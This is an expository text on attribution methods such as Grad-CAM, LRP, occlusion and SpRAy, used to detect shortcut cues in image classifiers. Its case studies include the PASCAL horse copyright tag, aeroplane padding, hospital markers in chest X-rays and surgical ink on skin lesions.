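The last convolutional layer of a network outputs a stack of small grids, called feature maps. Each one records how strongly a certain pattern, such as fur or lettering, occurs in each part of the image. Class activation mapping (CAM) adds these grids together, weighted by their importance for the class, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The original version worked only for networks that average each grid and feed the averages straight into the class score. *Grad-CAM* (2016) extended the idea to many more convolutional networks by taking the weights from gradients:

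map = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A_k)

Here A_k is the k-th feature map, and w_k is the gradient of the class score with respect to A_k, averaged over all its cells. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the attribution map shows no evidence against the class. Computing it takes one forward pass and a partial backward pass.

The grid is coarse, typically 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A line of text 60 pixels long and 10 high would appear as a blob several times its height, and the map could not separate it from whatever lies just above it. Using an earlier layer changes the map, because its grid is finer but its features are simpler and less closely tied to the class.

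Averaging the gradients can also hide a cue in a corner. Suppose a lettering feature has a gradient of 4.9 in the bottom-left cell and 0 in the other 48, because lettering elsewhere doesn't affect the score. Its weight is 4.9/49 = 0.1. A grass feature with a gradient of 0.5 in every cell has a weight of 0.5. If both features have an activation of 1 in the corner, the lettering adds 0.1 to the map there and the grass adds 0.5, even though the score is nearly ten times as sensitive to the lettering. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying the gradient and the activation cell by cell. The problem doesn't arise in networks that average each feature over the grid and compute the class score directly from those averages, because each feature then has the same gradient in every cell.

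### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion uses no gradients. A program covers one patch of the image, for example with a grey square, and records the drop in the score:

effect of patch P = f(x) − f(x with P covered)

Occlusion hides a square of the image, measures the effect on the network's output, then moves the square and repeats. With a square 16 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time, a 224-by-224 image needs 27 × 27 = 729 runs of the network. Because the map shows the measured effect of hiding each region, it comes closest to the intervention tests that confirm a suspected cue.

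It has two weaknesses. The training photographs probably had no grey squares on them, so the square itself may cause part of the drop. And as the second model shows, hiding one region has no effect if another is enough by itself. This could easily happen with shortcuts, for example if a photograph has the same agency's name in two corners and the square covers only one.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) partly solves the second problem by hiding several regions at once. It divides the image into segments of similar colour, makes many copies with random segments hidden, and records the score for each. It then fits a simple formula that adds up one number per visible segment, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. These numbers form the map. For f = min(t + h, 1), the score is 0 with both inputs hidden and 1 in the other three cases. A fit that weights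 all four cases equally gives each input 0.5. Giving more weight to cases closer to the original, as LIME does, lowers both numbers.

### Small cues at the edge of an image

Not every method handles copyright tags, rulers and borders well, because they are small or thin and lie near the edge. The times below are rough averages from the comparison by Nishankar and colleagues, who used a single graphics processor. Their time for LRP comes from a version for transformers.

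| Method | Finest detail at 224 × 224 | Time per map | Small cue at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One pixel | Under 0.1 s | Sharp but speckled; lost if the score is saturated |
| LRP | One pixel, or coarser with the flat rule | Under 0.1 s | Sharp with suitable rules |
| Integrated gradients | One pixel | About 0.5 s | Sharp unless the cue matches the baseline |
| Grad-CAM | 32 × 32 pixels | Under 0.1 s | Blurred into its surroundings |
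| LIME | One segment | About 1.5 s | Clear only if the cue has its own segment |
| Occlusion | One patch | About 11 s | Clear if the patch fits the cue |

At these speeds, Grad-CAM maps for 10,000 images take about five minutes, and occlusion maps take more than a day. It makes sense to search for cues with a fast method that scores single pixels, then apply occlusion to a few images, using a patch shaped like the suspected cue.

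A thin line of coloured pixels along an edge is easy to overlook, so it helps to add up the scores there as well and compare the border's share of the relevance with its share of the image area. A border 10 pixels wide takes up 17% of a 224-by-224 image, so it would hold 17% of the relevance even if the map were uniform. Occlusion programs can also miss the edge. If a 50-pixel square moves 50 pixels at a time and the program stops at the last complete square, it never covers the final 24 pixels.

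### Maps for vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers. The standard design cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-by-224 image gives 196 patches. The network then repeatedly mixes information between the patches, using attention weights to control how much each patch takes from every other patch. An extra "class token" collects information from the patches, and the network computes the class scores from this token.

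Attention rollout combines the attention tables of all the layers to estimate how much of each patch reaches the class token. It doesn't use the class score, so the map is the same for "horse" as for "car" and can't show which answer a tag supports. AttnLRP extends LRP to transformers, with rules for the steps that compute and apply the attention weights. In their comparison, Nishankar and colleagues used AttnLRP only on the standard design, because the published software has no specific rules for the newer kinds of attention.

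Grad-CAM runs on most of these networks, but the quality of its maps varies. The labelled object covered 18% of a test image on average, so an uninformative map would place about 18% of its total score there. Grad-CAM placed 56% on the object for a standard transformer and 60% for the newer MaxViT, but only 27% for the larger of two EfficientViT networks, which use a "linear" form of attention that needs less computation.

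In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure to the lack of a final grid of features. The same group's earlier comparison contradicts that, because the researchers checked and found a 7-by-7 grid. The grid's activity was unusually even across the image, and this evenness is the better-supported explanation for the failure.

*HiLRP* breaks the attention and downsampling steps of many transformers into four basic types of operation and gives each a rule that conserves relevance. When the researchers instead applied AttnLRP to five newer designs, using ordinary gradients wherever it had no rule, the relevance either shrank to zero inside the network or grew several times too large. The maps still tended to highlight the object, so looking at them would not have revealed the problem. Comparing the sum of the pixel scores with the class score reveals this kind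 of error and takes almost no time.

A transformer receives each patch's position as a separate set of numbers, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) passes relevance to these as well as to the patch contents. The position scores spread over whole objects, while the usual AttnLRP maps highlight a few patches. Position scores could matter for a cue that works only in a particular corner, but the experiments did not test that. *MambaLIFT* (2026) covers VMamba, a network that doesn't use attention, by dividing up the difference between an image's score and a reference image's score, as the older method DeepLIFT does.

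Most of these comparisons give high scores to maps that highlight the labelled object, which is the wrong standard for an audit. If a model recognises horses by a tag, an accurate map would highlight the tag and score badly. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar objection in 2017, noting that an object's surroundings can contribute to a prediction. *HiLRP* reports that a fixed blob in the middle of the picture, computed without looking at the image, gets a near-perfect score on a popular test of this kind. A method that favours the centre could therefore rank first while missing every cue at the edge.

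### Choices to make and report

An attribution map explains one number, which the auditor has to choose. Suppose the score for "horse" is 3t + h and the score for "car" is 3t + c, where t is the strength of the tag, and h and c are the strengths of the horse's and car's outlines. A map for "horse" gives the tag 3, but the tag raises both scores equally, so it doesn't affect which is higher. A map of the difference between the two scores gives the tag zero. A map of the probability of "horse" can also differ from a map of its raw score, because the probability depends on the scores of all the classes. For a misclassified image, the auditor also has to choose between mapping the model's answer and mapping the correct label. A map for the model's answer can show what contributed to the error.

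The colour scale can mislead too. Many programs stretch each map so that its highest score gets the brightest colour, which makes a map whose largest score is 0.001 look as strong as one whose largest score is 10. Using the same scale for all the images avoids this. Some programs also drop the signs, as Nishankar and colleagues did to compare methods fairly, but then a tag that lowers the "horse" score looks the same as one that raises it. Adding up a pixel's scores for the three colour channels can hide their effects, because +2 for red and −2 for green cancel out.

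Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices, including the output, the baseline, the way of hiding features, the number of steps or samples, and any change to the scores before display. The report should also list the rules used for LRP and the layer used for Grad-CAM. Readers need these details when two methods disagree, as they often do. The survey cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between different methods' scores for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Before treating a disagreement as a finding about the model, an auditor should check that both maps explain the same output and use the same baseline.

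The choice of images limits what any of these methods can find. Most of the methods show a cue only in images that contain it, so a few attractive examples are not enough. If 5% of a class's images have a tag, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none, and a sample of 60 still has a 5% chance. The sample should include both correctly and incorrectly classified images. An auditor who already suspects a cue should also include images with and without it. For an unknown cue, the surest approach is to compute a map for every image in the class, but this produces far too many maps to inspect one by one, so they need to be grouped.

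## Surveying the maps of a whole dataset: the watermark in horse photographs

Researchers found the best-known shortcut in image classification by looking at single maps, and later used it to test a method that groups maps automatically. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, for years a standard test collection, with 9,963 images labelled with 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network, with a deep convolutional network. (Sebastian Bach later took the name Lapuschkin, so the paper is also cited as Lapuschkin et al., 2016, after its conference version.) The two classifiers had almost the same average precision on horses, 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network.

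In the network's LRP maps, the high scores lay on the horse and its rider. In the Fisher vector classifier's map of one photograph, almost all the relevance lay on a small copyright tag in the bottom-left corner. The classifier's average map for the whole horse class was also bright in that corner. The researchers then found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about a fifth of the horse images, all from a single horse-themed website. According to the researchers, nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade.

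The Fisher vector classifier had learned the tag, although retellings of this case often say that a deep network had. Removing the tag left the network's prediction and map practically unchanged. This doesn't show that deep networks resist such cues, because the two models had learned from different images. The Fisher vector classifier was trained only on the 2007 collection. The network was trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection whose categories include zebras and sorrel horses, and then on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the earlier training on ImageNet is one reason the network relied on the animals.

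### How a Fisher vector classifier works

A Fisher vector classifier converts a picture into a long list of statistics about its small patches, then computes a weighted sum of them. The version in this study has six steps:

1. Shrink the picture to at most 480 pixels on its longer side and convert it to grey.
2. Describe many overlapping patches by the strength and direction of the edges in them. Each description has 128 numbers, which the program compresses to 80.
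3. Compare each patch with 256 typical patterns learned from the training images, and estimate the probability γ_k that the patch belongs to pattern k.
4. Record how the patch differs from each pattern, and average the results over all the patches.
5. Do this separately for eight areas: the whole picture, three strips and four quarters.
6. Take the square root of each number's size, keep its sign, rescale the list and add everything up using one learned weight per number. A positive total means "horse".

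The main term in step 4 is

γ_k(l) × (l − μ_k) / (σ_k √π_k)

where l is the patch's description, μ_k and σ_k are the mean and spread of pattern k, and π_k is its overall frequency. Two similar terms record how common the pattern is and how much the patches vary around it. That makes 256 × (1 + 80 + 80) = 41,216 numbers per area, or about 330,000 for all eight.

Averaging discards the arrangement of the patches within an area, so the classifier has little information about an object's shape. But step 5 preserves rough position, which Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect encouraged the shortcut. A tag that is always in the bottom-left corner changes the numbers for that quarter in much the same way each time, so the classifier can detect it with a few large weights. The square root in step 6 probably helps too, because a number one hundredth the size of another becomes one tenth its size, which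 favours small features such as lettering.

LRP works back through the same steps and uses the flat rule to get from patches to pixels, which makes these maps blurrier than the network's. Before relying on the maps, Bach and colleagues replaced the patch descriptions with random ones, starting in the regions with the highest relevance. The classifier's score fell faster than when they replaced the descriptions region by region in random order.

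### Removing the tag and adding it to a car

The maps suggested that the tag mattered, and the researchers tested this with two edited pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. The bright spot in the corner of the map disappeared, while the rest of the map stayed the same. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The classifier correctly found no horse in it, but found one after they added the tag.

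The model consists of 20 separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each kind of object, so the horse classifier's output can change whatever the car classifier does. The second test therefore didn't necessarily turn "car" into "horse", although it is often described that way. The tag clearly made the difference in this picture, but the meadow may also have helped, since horses often stand on grass. The test doesn't show that the tag would have the same effect against any background.

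Two pictures are a small sample, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also split the horse photographs in the test set into those with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both groups. This comparison is weaker evidence than an edit, but it agrees with the edits and covers the whole class.

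### What the tag cannot explain

Only a fifth of the horse images have a tag, so the tag alone can't account for an average precision of 80.45%. Suppose that one image in 20 shows a horse, and that a fifth of the horse images and none of the others have a tag. A model that responds only to the tag would rank the tagged horse images first and all the other images in random order, giving an average precision of about 27%.

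By the same reasoning, even if every tagged horse contributes a perfect 1 to the average, the untagged horses must average at least roughly 76% for the overall figure to reach 80.45%. The classifier therefore ranked untagged horses well too, although not necessarily by looking at the animals.

Many of the remaining photographs came from show-jumping events, and in these the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the wooden hurdles. The network also did better on pictures with hurdles, perhaps because of the horses' pose. Photographers had often taken these pictures from the front in mid-jump, when a horse looks tall and narrow, and the network did better on tall, narrow horses. Comparing results with and without hurdles could not separate the effect of the hurdle from that of the pose. The network's maps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees and left the hurdles dark, which provisionally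 suggests that it did not rely on the hurdles. Editing the hurdles out would be a stronger test.

### Measuring relevance outside the object

PASCAL VOC includes a rectangle drawn around each object, which the researchers used to measure how far each model relied on the surroundings. They computed

μ = (average relevance per pixel outside the box) / (average relevance per pixel inside it)

counting only positive relevance. If the box covers 40% of the picture but holds only 20% of the relevance, μ is (0.8/0.6)/(0.2/0.4), or about 2.7. A uniform map would give 1.

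The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the network. Boats and aeroplanes stood out most, followed by furniture and other indoor objects, which often appear in the same rooms. In the boat maps, the relevance lay on the water. The boats themselves often counted as evidence against "boat", apparently because they hid the water behind them. A person standing in front of the water also counted against "boat". When the researchers showed the classifier a shipwreck on land, it rejected "boat" and answered "aeroplane". It still reached an average precision of 70.88% on boats, against 77.20% for the network, because nearly all the boats in the collection were on water. For aeroplanes, it relied partly on plain sky in the upper half of the picture.

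This ratio would not have exposed the copyright tag. Horses were not among the extreme classes, and an average over the class includes the four-fifths of images without a tag. The ratio also does not distinguish a tag from a hurdle or a patch of grass. A low ratio can also mislead. The Fisher vector classifier had a low ratio for sheep, but it responded to the texture of the wool and ignored the animal's outline, and its average precision was only 49.58%, compared with 74.04% for the network. The boxes are imprecise too, since a rectangle around a climbing aeroplane contains a lot of sky.

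### SpRAy, step by step

Averages mix different strategies together. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the maps into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few from each. The researchers applied it to one class at a time:

1. **Compute the maps.** They made an LRP map for every test image of the class.
2. **Shrink them.** They added up the relevance within each cell of a 20-by-20 grid, so every map became a list of 400 numbers. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave similar results.
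3. **Link similar maps.** They linked each map to its k nearest neighbours, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps. For 150 maps, k is about 5.
4. **Look for a gap.** They computed a set of numbers, called eigenvalues, that show how many groups the links form.
5. **Inspect the groups.** They assigned each map to a group, plotted the groups in two dimensions and looked at examples.

The eigenvalues in step 4 come from the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. W is a table with a 1 for each linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and D is a table with each map's number of links on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups.

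For example, if four maps form two linked pairs with no links between them, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The two zeros mean two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 connects one pair to the other, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one eigenvalue is now zero, but the large jump after the second value, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. When groups overlap heavily, the eigenvalues rise gradually without a clear gap. The researchers used a normalised version of L, which let them compare classes with different numbers of images.

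The Fisher vector classifier's horse maps showed gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. Inspection of the four groups revealed these strategies:

- a horse and its rider
- the tag in upright photographs
- hurdles and other signs of a riding event
- the tag in wide photographs

The tag probably produced two groups because step 2 squeezes upright and wide pictures into the same square grid, which changes the tag's shape and position. The network's maps and the photographs themselves both had their largest gap after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The photographs formed one group because a tag covers too few pixels to make two pictures look alike, which is why SpRAy groups the maps instead of the images.

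Researchers can also use the second eigenvalue to decide which classes to inspect first, since a low value suggests separate groups. Horses ranked first and boats second among the Fisher vector classifier's 20 classes. The horse photographs were a useful check of the method, but an easier test than the aeroplanes, because the researchers already knew about the tag and could recognise it in the groups.

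### The padding around the aeroplanes

Bach and colleagues had concluded that the deep network relied on objects and ignored their context. SpRAy revealed an exception in the same network. For the network's aeroplane maps, there were large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues, and one small group of maps had high relevance along the top and bottom edges of the picture. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, manual inspection of maps for all 20 classes had missed this pattern.

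The researchers had added the edges when preparing the photographs. The network needed square inputs, so they shrank each picture to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the empty strips by repeating the border pixels. The network then received the central 227 by 227 pixels. In a wide photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this adds plain blue strips above and below the picture, and the network had learned to treat smooth strips as a sign of an aeroplane.

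To test this, the researchers made the pictures square in five other ways and measured the change in the average aeroplane score:

| Change to the picture | Effect on aeroplane photographs |
|---|---|
| Fill the strips with random noise | Largest drop |
| Fill them with one random colour | Smaller drop than with noise |
| Fill them with a mirror image of the photograph | Drop |
| Crop the photograph to a square | Drop |
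| Fill them with sky blue | Smallest drop |

Noise might lower the score simply because it is unlike anything in ordinary photographs, and cropping removes part of the scene. The results for pictures without aeroplanes are therefore important, because plain sky-blue strips raised the aeroplane score in these, while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. Strips above and below the picture, tested on about 3,800 wide photographs, had a larger effect than strips at the sides, tested on about 900 upright ones. This matches the maps, which were brightest at the top and bottom.

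These tests cover far more images than the two edits for the horse tag, but they measure changes in a score, not how many answers the padding determined. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network did not depend mainly on the padding, because most of the relevance in its aeroplane maps lay on the aeroplanes. They still expect many false alarms from a camera pointed at an empty sky. The problem came from a routine step in preparing the images, so checking the original photographs for tags and borders would not have revealed it.

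### Searching a thousand classes

Comparing eigenvalues by eye is practical for 20 classes, but not for ImageNet's 1,000. Anders, Weber and colleagues automated the ranking in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020; journal version 2022). They divided each class's maps into groups in several ways and measured how far apart the groups were relative to the spread within them. The average of these measurements, τ, is high when a class's maps form clearly distinct groups.

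The researchers computed τ for the widely used network VGG-16, then looked for suspicious cues by hand in the 20 classes with the highest values, the 20 with the lowest and 63 others chosen at random. Within the top 20, a higher τ was a good indicator of a suspicious cue. In the other two samples, it predicted such cues little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-ranked classes contained them. A high τ is therefore a good reason to inspect a class, but a low τ doesn't rule out a suspicious cue. These results depend on the researchers' own judgement of which cues looked suspicious, made before any test of whether the network relied on them.

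The class with the highest τ was "laptop", which contained many almost identical computer-generated pictures of one laptop lid with different designs printed on it. Other groups shared a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, a grey border around mountain bikes, Chinese characters across cardboard boxes, and the heads of mannequins wearing stoles (a kind of shawl).

Some cues are hard to find in pixel maps because they have no fixed position. The team therefore also grouped relevance scores from the network's inner layers, which respond to more complex features wherever they occur. For swimming trunks, the groups separated best in one of these layers. The two most distinct of the 32 groups showed good examples of swimming trunks. The third showed the suspicious cue, men's bare upper bodies, so an auditor who looked only at the most distinct group would have missed it.

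### What removing the cues did to accuracy

Once SpRAy has identified the images with a cue, developers can try to make the model ignore it. Anders and colleagues tested two methods. The first adds the cue to images from other classes and continues training, so that the cue no longer indicates one class. The second leaves the network's weights alone and changes its internal features. It finds the direction v that best separates images with the cue from images without it, then replaces each image's value along v with that of an average clean image:

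h(x) = x − v(vᵀx) + v(vᵀz)

Here x represents the image's internal features, z is the average of those features over images without the cue, and v has length 1. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that this needs no retraining if the cue occurs in only one class, because the shortcut and the correct rule give the same answers for images without the cue.

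It is hard to judge whether removing a shortcut has improved a classifier, because the removal may lower its score on ordinary test images. An experiment with handwritten digits shows how small that loss can be. For each digit in turn, the researchers coloured 20% of its examples and trained a network on the result. The colour improved accuracy on similar test images by only about 0.02%. But when they coloured every test image, the accuracy of some networks fell from about 99% to as little as 10%, because they gave the same answer for almost every digit. After further training with colour added to all the digits, the networks again reached about 99% on both tests.

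On ImageNet, the first method gave mixed results. The team compared it with ordinary retraining for the same length of time, using 100 classes. Accuracy on unmodified images was about the same. The table shows the results when the team pasted a cue into every test image.

| Class and cue | Accuracy compared with ordinary retraining |
|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle: cutting pattern | Much higher, at about 50% |
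| Carton: Chinese characters | Clearly higher |
| Stole: mannequin head | Slightly higher |
| Garbage truck: watermark | Very slightly higher at best |
| Carton: small watermark at bottom right | No visible difference |
| Stole: rounded picture corners | No visible difference |

For the last three cues, there was little to repair, since pasting them into every image had barely reduced accuracy. The garbage truck watermark formed a well-separated group and was bright in the maps, but it rarely changed the network's answer. It may still have raised the "garbage truck" score without making it the highest of the 100. An auditor who wants to know whether a cue matters should therefore measure both the class score and the final answers.

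Applying the same method to internal features gave much larger improvements, and the second method also worked well in most cases. With mannequin heads, adding the cue's direction to the features of other images cut the average output for the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 (the maximum is 1), and the correction restored it to 0.87. But these tests added and removed the same computed direction, so they show only that the network became insensitive to that direction, which may not be quite the same as the cue. For example, every picture with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the direction could represent the corners, the stole or both. When the researchers applied the correction in a late layer, relevance decreased mainly on the stole and increased on the corners.

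### What still needs a person, and when grouping fails

Software now handles most of the routine work. In a 2026 paper, Anders and colleagues describe three free programs: Zennit computes the maps, CoRelAy groups them, and ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser. In one of their examples, CoRelAy divides the maps into 2 to 20 groups and saves each intermediate result, so the user can change one setting without starting again. In ViRelAy, the user can select a group in the plot and see its photographs beside their maps.

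The programs can't determine whether a group's shared feature is a legitimate clue, because that depends on what the classifier is for. The jigsaw pattern in the table, for example, is the only sign in many of the pictures that the object is a jigsaw puzzle. A person also has to spot the feature, which may be harder for a slight blur than for a watermark.

Grouping can also miss a cue. In the digit experiment, the maps separated coloured from white examples for six of the ten digits. For the digit 8, the network often predicted "8" when the colour was present, but the separation score was close to zero. For the digit 1, the groups were distinct, but the colour caused relatively few errors.

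The way SpRAy works suggests that it is likely to fail in three situations. If a cue appears in every image of a class, all the maps may look alike and form a single group. An average map would be more useful in that case, as it was for the water below the boats. If a cue's position varies between images, its maps may not resemble each other, because the standard method compares them position by position. And a very rare cue can't form a completely separate group, because every map is linked to its k nearest neighbours. With 150 maps and k = 5, a separate group needs at least six maps, or 4% of the class. An auditor can reduce these risks by checking the average map, grouping relevance from inner layers as well as pixels, and looking at maps that don't fit any group.

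## Reading maps of medical images: hospital markers, rulers and skin ink

Shortcuts are harder to judge in medical images than in the horse photographs, where anyone who noticed the copyright tag could tell it had nothing to do with horses. In a medical image, the suspicious feature may be a metal letter, a ruler or a faint trace of the scanner, and a layperson often can't see the disease at all. In the well-known medical cases, the strongest evidence came from comparing scores on carefully chosen sets of images. Attribution maps mostly supplied leads or illustrations, though retellings tend to credit them with the discovery.

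### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 112,120 of them, Mount Sinai Hospital 42,396 and a patient-care network in Indiana 3,807. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

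Part of this gap was real. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to go to the radiology department, so staff X-rayed them on the ward with portable machines. But the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

The researchers took DenseNet-121, a standard network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and trained it further on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They kept all of a patient's images from these two hospitals in the same data split, and used the Indiana images only for external testing. The table shows the AUC for pneumonia.

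| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both together | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The first sign of a problem is in the bottom row, where the model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's images separately. As in the earlier example of two hospitals with unequal disease rates, combining the images adds pairs in which the ill patient comes from one hospital and the healthy patient from the other.

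By a rough calculation from the published figures, these mixed pairs make up about three quarters of all pairs in the combined test set, and in about 98% of them the ill patient is the one from Mount Sinai. To reach 0.931 overall, the model must have ranked about 98% of the mixed pairs correctly. It could have done equally well on them by always ranking the Mount Sinai patient higher.

After outside review, Zech and colleagues added a direct test of this idea. They scored each patient by their hospital's pneumonia rate, ignoring the X-ray, and got an AUC of 0.861.

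The model trained on data from both hospitals still had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, so the extra data may have helped it. But a developer who saw only the AUC of 0.931 would have expected far too much of it there. The size of the overestimate is uncertain, since only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval for the Indiana AUC of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

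### What the maps of the metal markers showed

A model can exploit the difference between hospitals only if it can recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network solely to identify the hospital. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from the NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

The famous heatmaps in this study explain the output of the network that recognises the hospital. They highlight a laterality marker, a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the picture to show which side of the body is which. Each hospital system tended to have its own kind of token, so the token helped the network recognise the hospital. Because the maps weren't made from the pneumonia model, they don't show whether that model used the token too.

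The maps also exaggerate the token's importance. They come from a 7-by-7 grid, like the class activation maps described earlier. For 100 NIH X-rays, the researchers calculated how confidently the model would identify the hospital from each of the 49 cells alone. An average of 35.7 cells per image each gave at least 95% certainty, and every image had at least 21 such cells. The corners were especially informative, but most of the image helped identify the hospital.

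To draw the maps of single images, the researchers subtracted the other two hospitals' scores from the NIH score in each cell, and then subtracted the average over the whole image. If 48 cells have a score of 5 after the first subtraction and the cell over the token has a score of 8, the average is about 5.06, so the token's cell ends up at about 2.94 and every other cell slightly below zero. The map then has one bright spot, although the other cells also pointed strongly to the NIH. The researchers state that this step isolates the most influential regions, but a reader who sees only the picture could conclude that covering the token would solve the problem.

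Departments within the same hospital were just as easy to tell apart. On 6,254 test images, a network made no errors in separating Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8%), so a model could also use the department as a cue for the disease. The researchers found the reason by looking through the images. The two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's X-rays had inverted colours, with air shown as white, and distinctive lettering. A model trained and tested at a single hospital could therefore still have relied on shortcuts.

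### Changing the disease rate instead of the image

Zech and colleagues left the markers in place and changed how well the hospital predicted the disease in the training data. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a model on each group. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every group, but the division of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
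|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two hospitals had the same rate, the model did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its AUC rose on the first two hospitals and fell in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise enough that the confidence intervals of the best and worst results overlap. But the gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals was statistically significant in all four groups with unequal rates.

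This is much stronger evidence than the heatmaps that the models relied on the hospital's identity, but it does not show which pixels they used. A model might have relied on the token, on the way one hospital's computers compress images, or on a mixture of many small differences. It is still unknown whether the pneumonia model used the metal token, as people often say it did.

### Where the ruler claim came from

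According to a similar story in dermatology, a skin-cancer classifier from Stanford University learned to associate rulers with cancer. The usual reference is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, October 2018), a short response to two letters in a dermatology journal. Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist and co-author of the response, had already made the claim in interviews about the classifier. He and his colleagues had trained it on nearly 130,000 images and described it in *Nature* in February 2017.

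One of these interviews is in a Daily Beast article, probably from 2017, since it says the *Nature* paper came out "in February". The article explains that dermatologists tend to measure only the lesions that worry them, so photographs with rulers showed cancer more often. As a result, the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Novoa gave the same account in *The artificial brain as doctor* (Dermatology Times, 1 January 2018), as "a small example" of how biases in a dataset can affect an algorithm.

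Neither article mentions an attribution map, reports how many photographs had rulers, or describes a test of the same lesion with and without a ruler. In these earliest accounts, the claim is an observation by a clinician who knew the data and had a sensible explanation for it.

A classifier can also be more likely to call a lesion cancer when there is a ruler in the image without relying on the ruler. Suppose that 60 of 100 lesions photographed with a ruler are malignant, and 20 of 100 photographed without one. A perfect classifier that looked only at the lesion would call 60% of the ruler photographs cancer and 20% of the others. To show reliance, someone has to add or remove the ruler while keeping the lesion the same.

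The Stanford classifier may well have relied on rulers, since the correlation existed and rulers are easy to detect. But the claim that this was discovered with a heatmap does not appear in the interviews.

### Surgical ink on moles

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before cutting it out. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) made the kind of comparison that the early ruler accounts lack. They tested a convolutional network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are close-up photographs taken through a skin microscope.

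The test used 130 lesions: 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. The researchers photographed each lesion before and after marking it with ink. They also cropped the markings out of the pictures by hand. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the network recognised, and specificity is the share of harmless moles that it called harmless.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmless moles called melanoma | AUC |
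|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The network wrongly flagged 58 harmless moles when there was ink on the skin, compared with 17 when there wasn't. The lesions were the same in both cases, so differences between patients can't explain the increase.

The AUC fell far less than the specificity because the ink raised the melanoma scores of the pictures in general. If ink moves a harmless mole from 0.3 to 0.6 and a melanoma from 0.8 to 0.9, the melanoma still ranks higher, so the AUC doesn't change. But a doctor who acts on every score above 0.5 now sends both patients for treatment. Every lesion in the experiment's inked set had ink on it. In a clinic where only some moles are marked, an inked mole could also outrank an unmarked melanoma, which could lower the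 AUC further. An auditor should therefore report the changes in scores and decisions as well as the AUC.

Winkler and colleagues also computed plain gradient maps, which linked the ink to the additional errors. The maps and the experiment support each other, but only the experiment shows how many more harmless moles the network flagged because of the ink.

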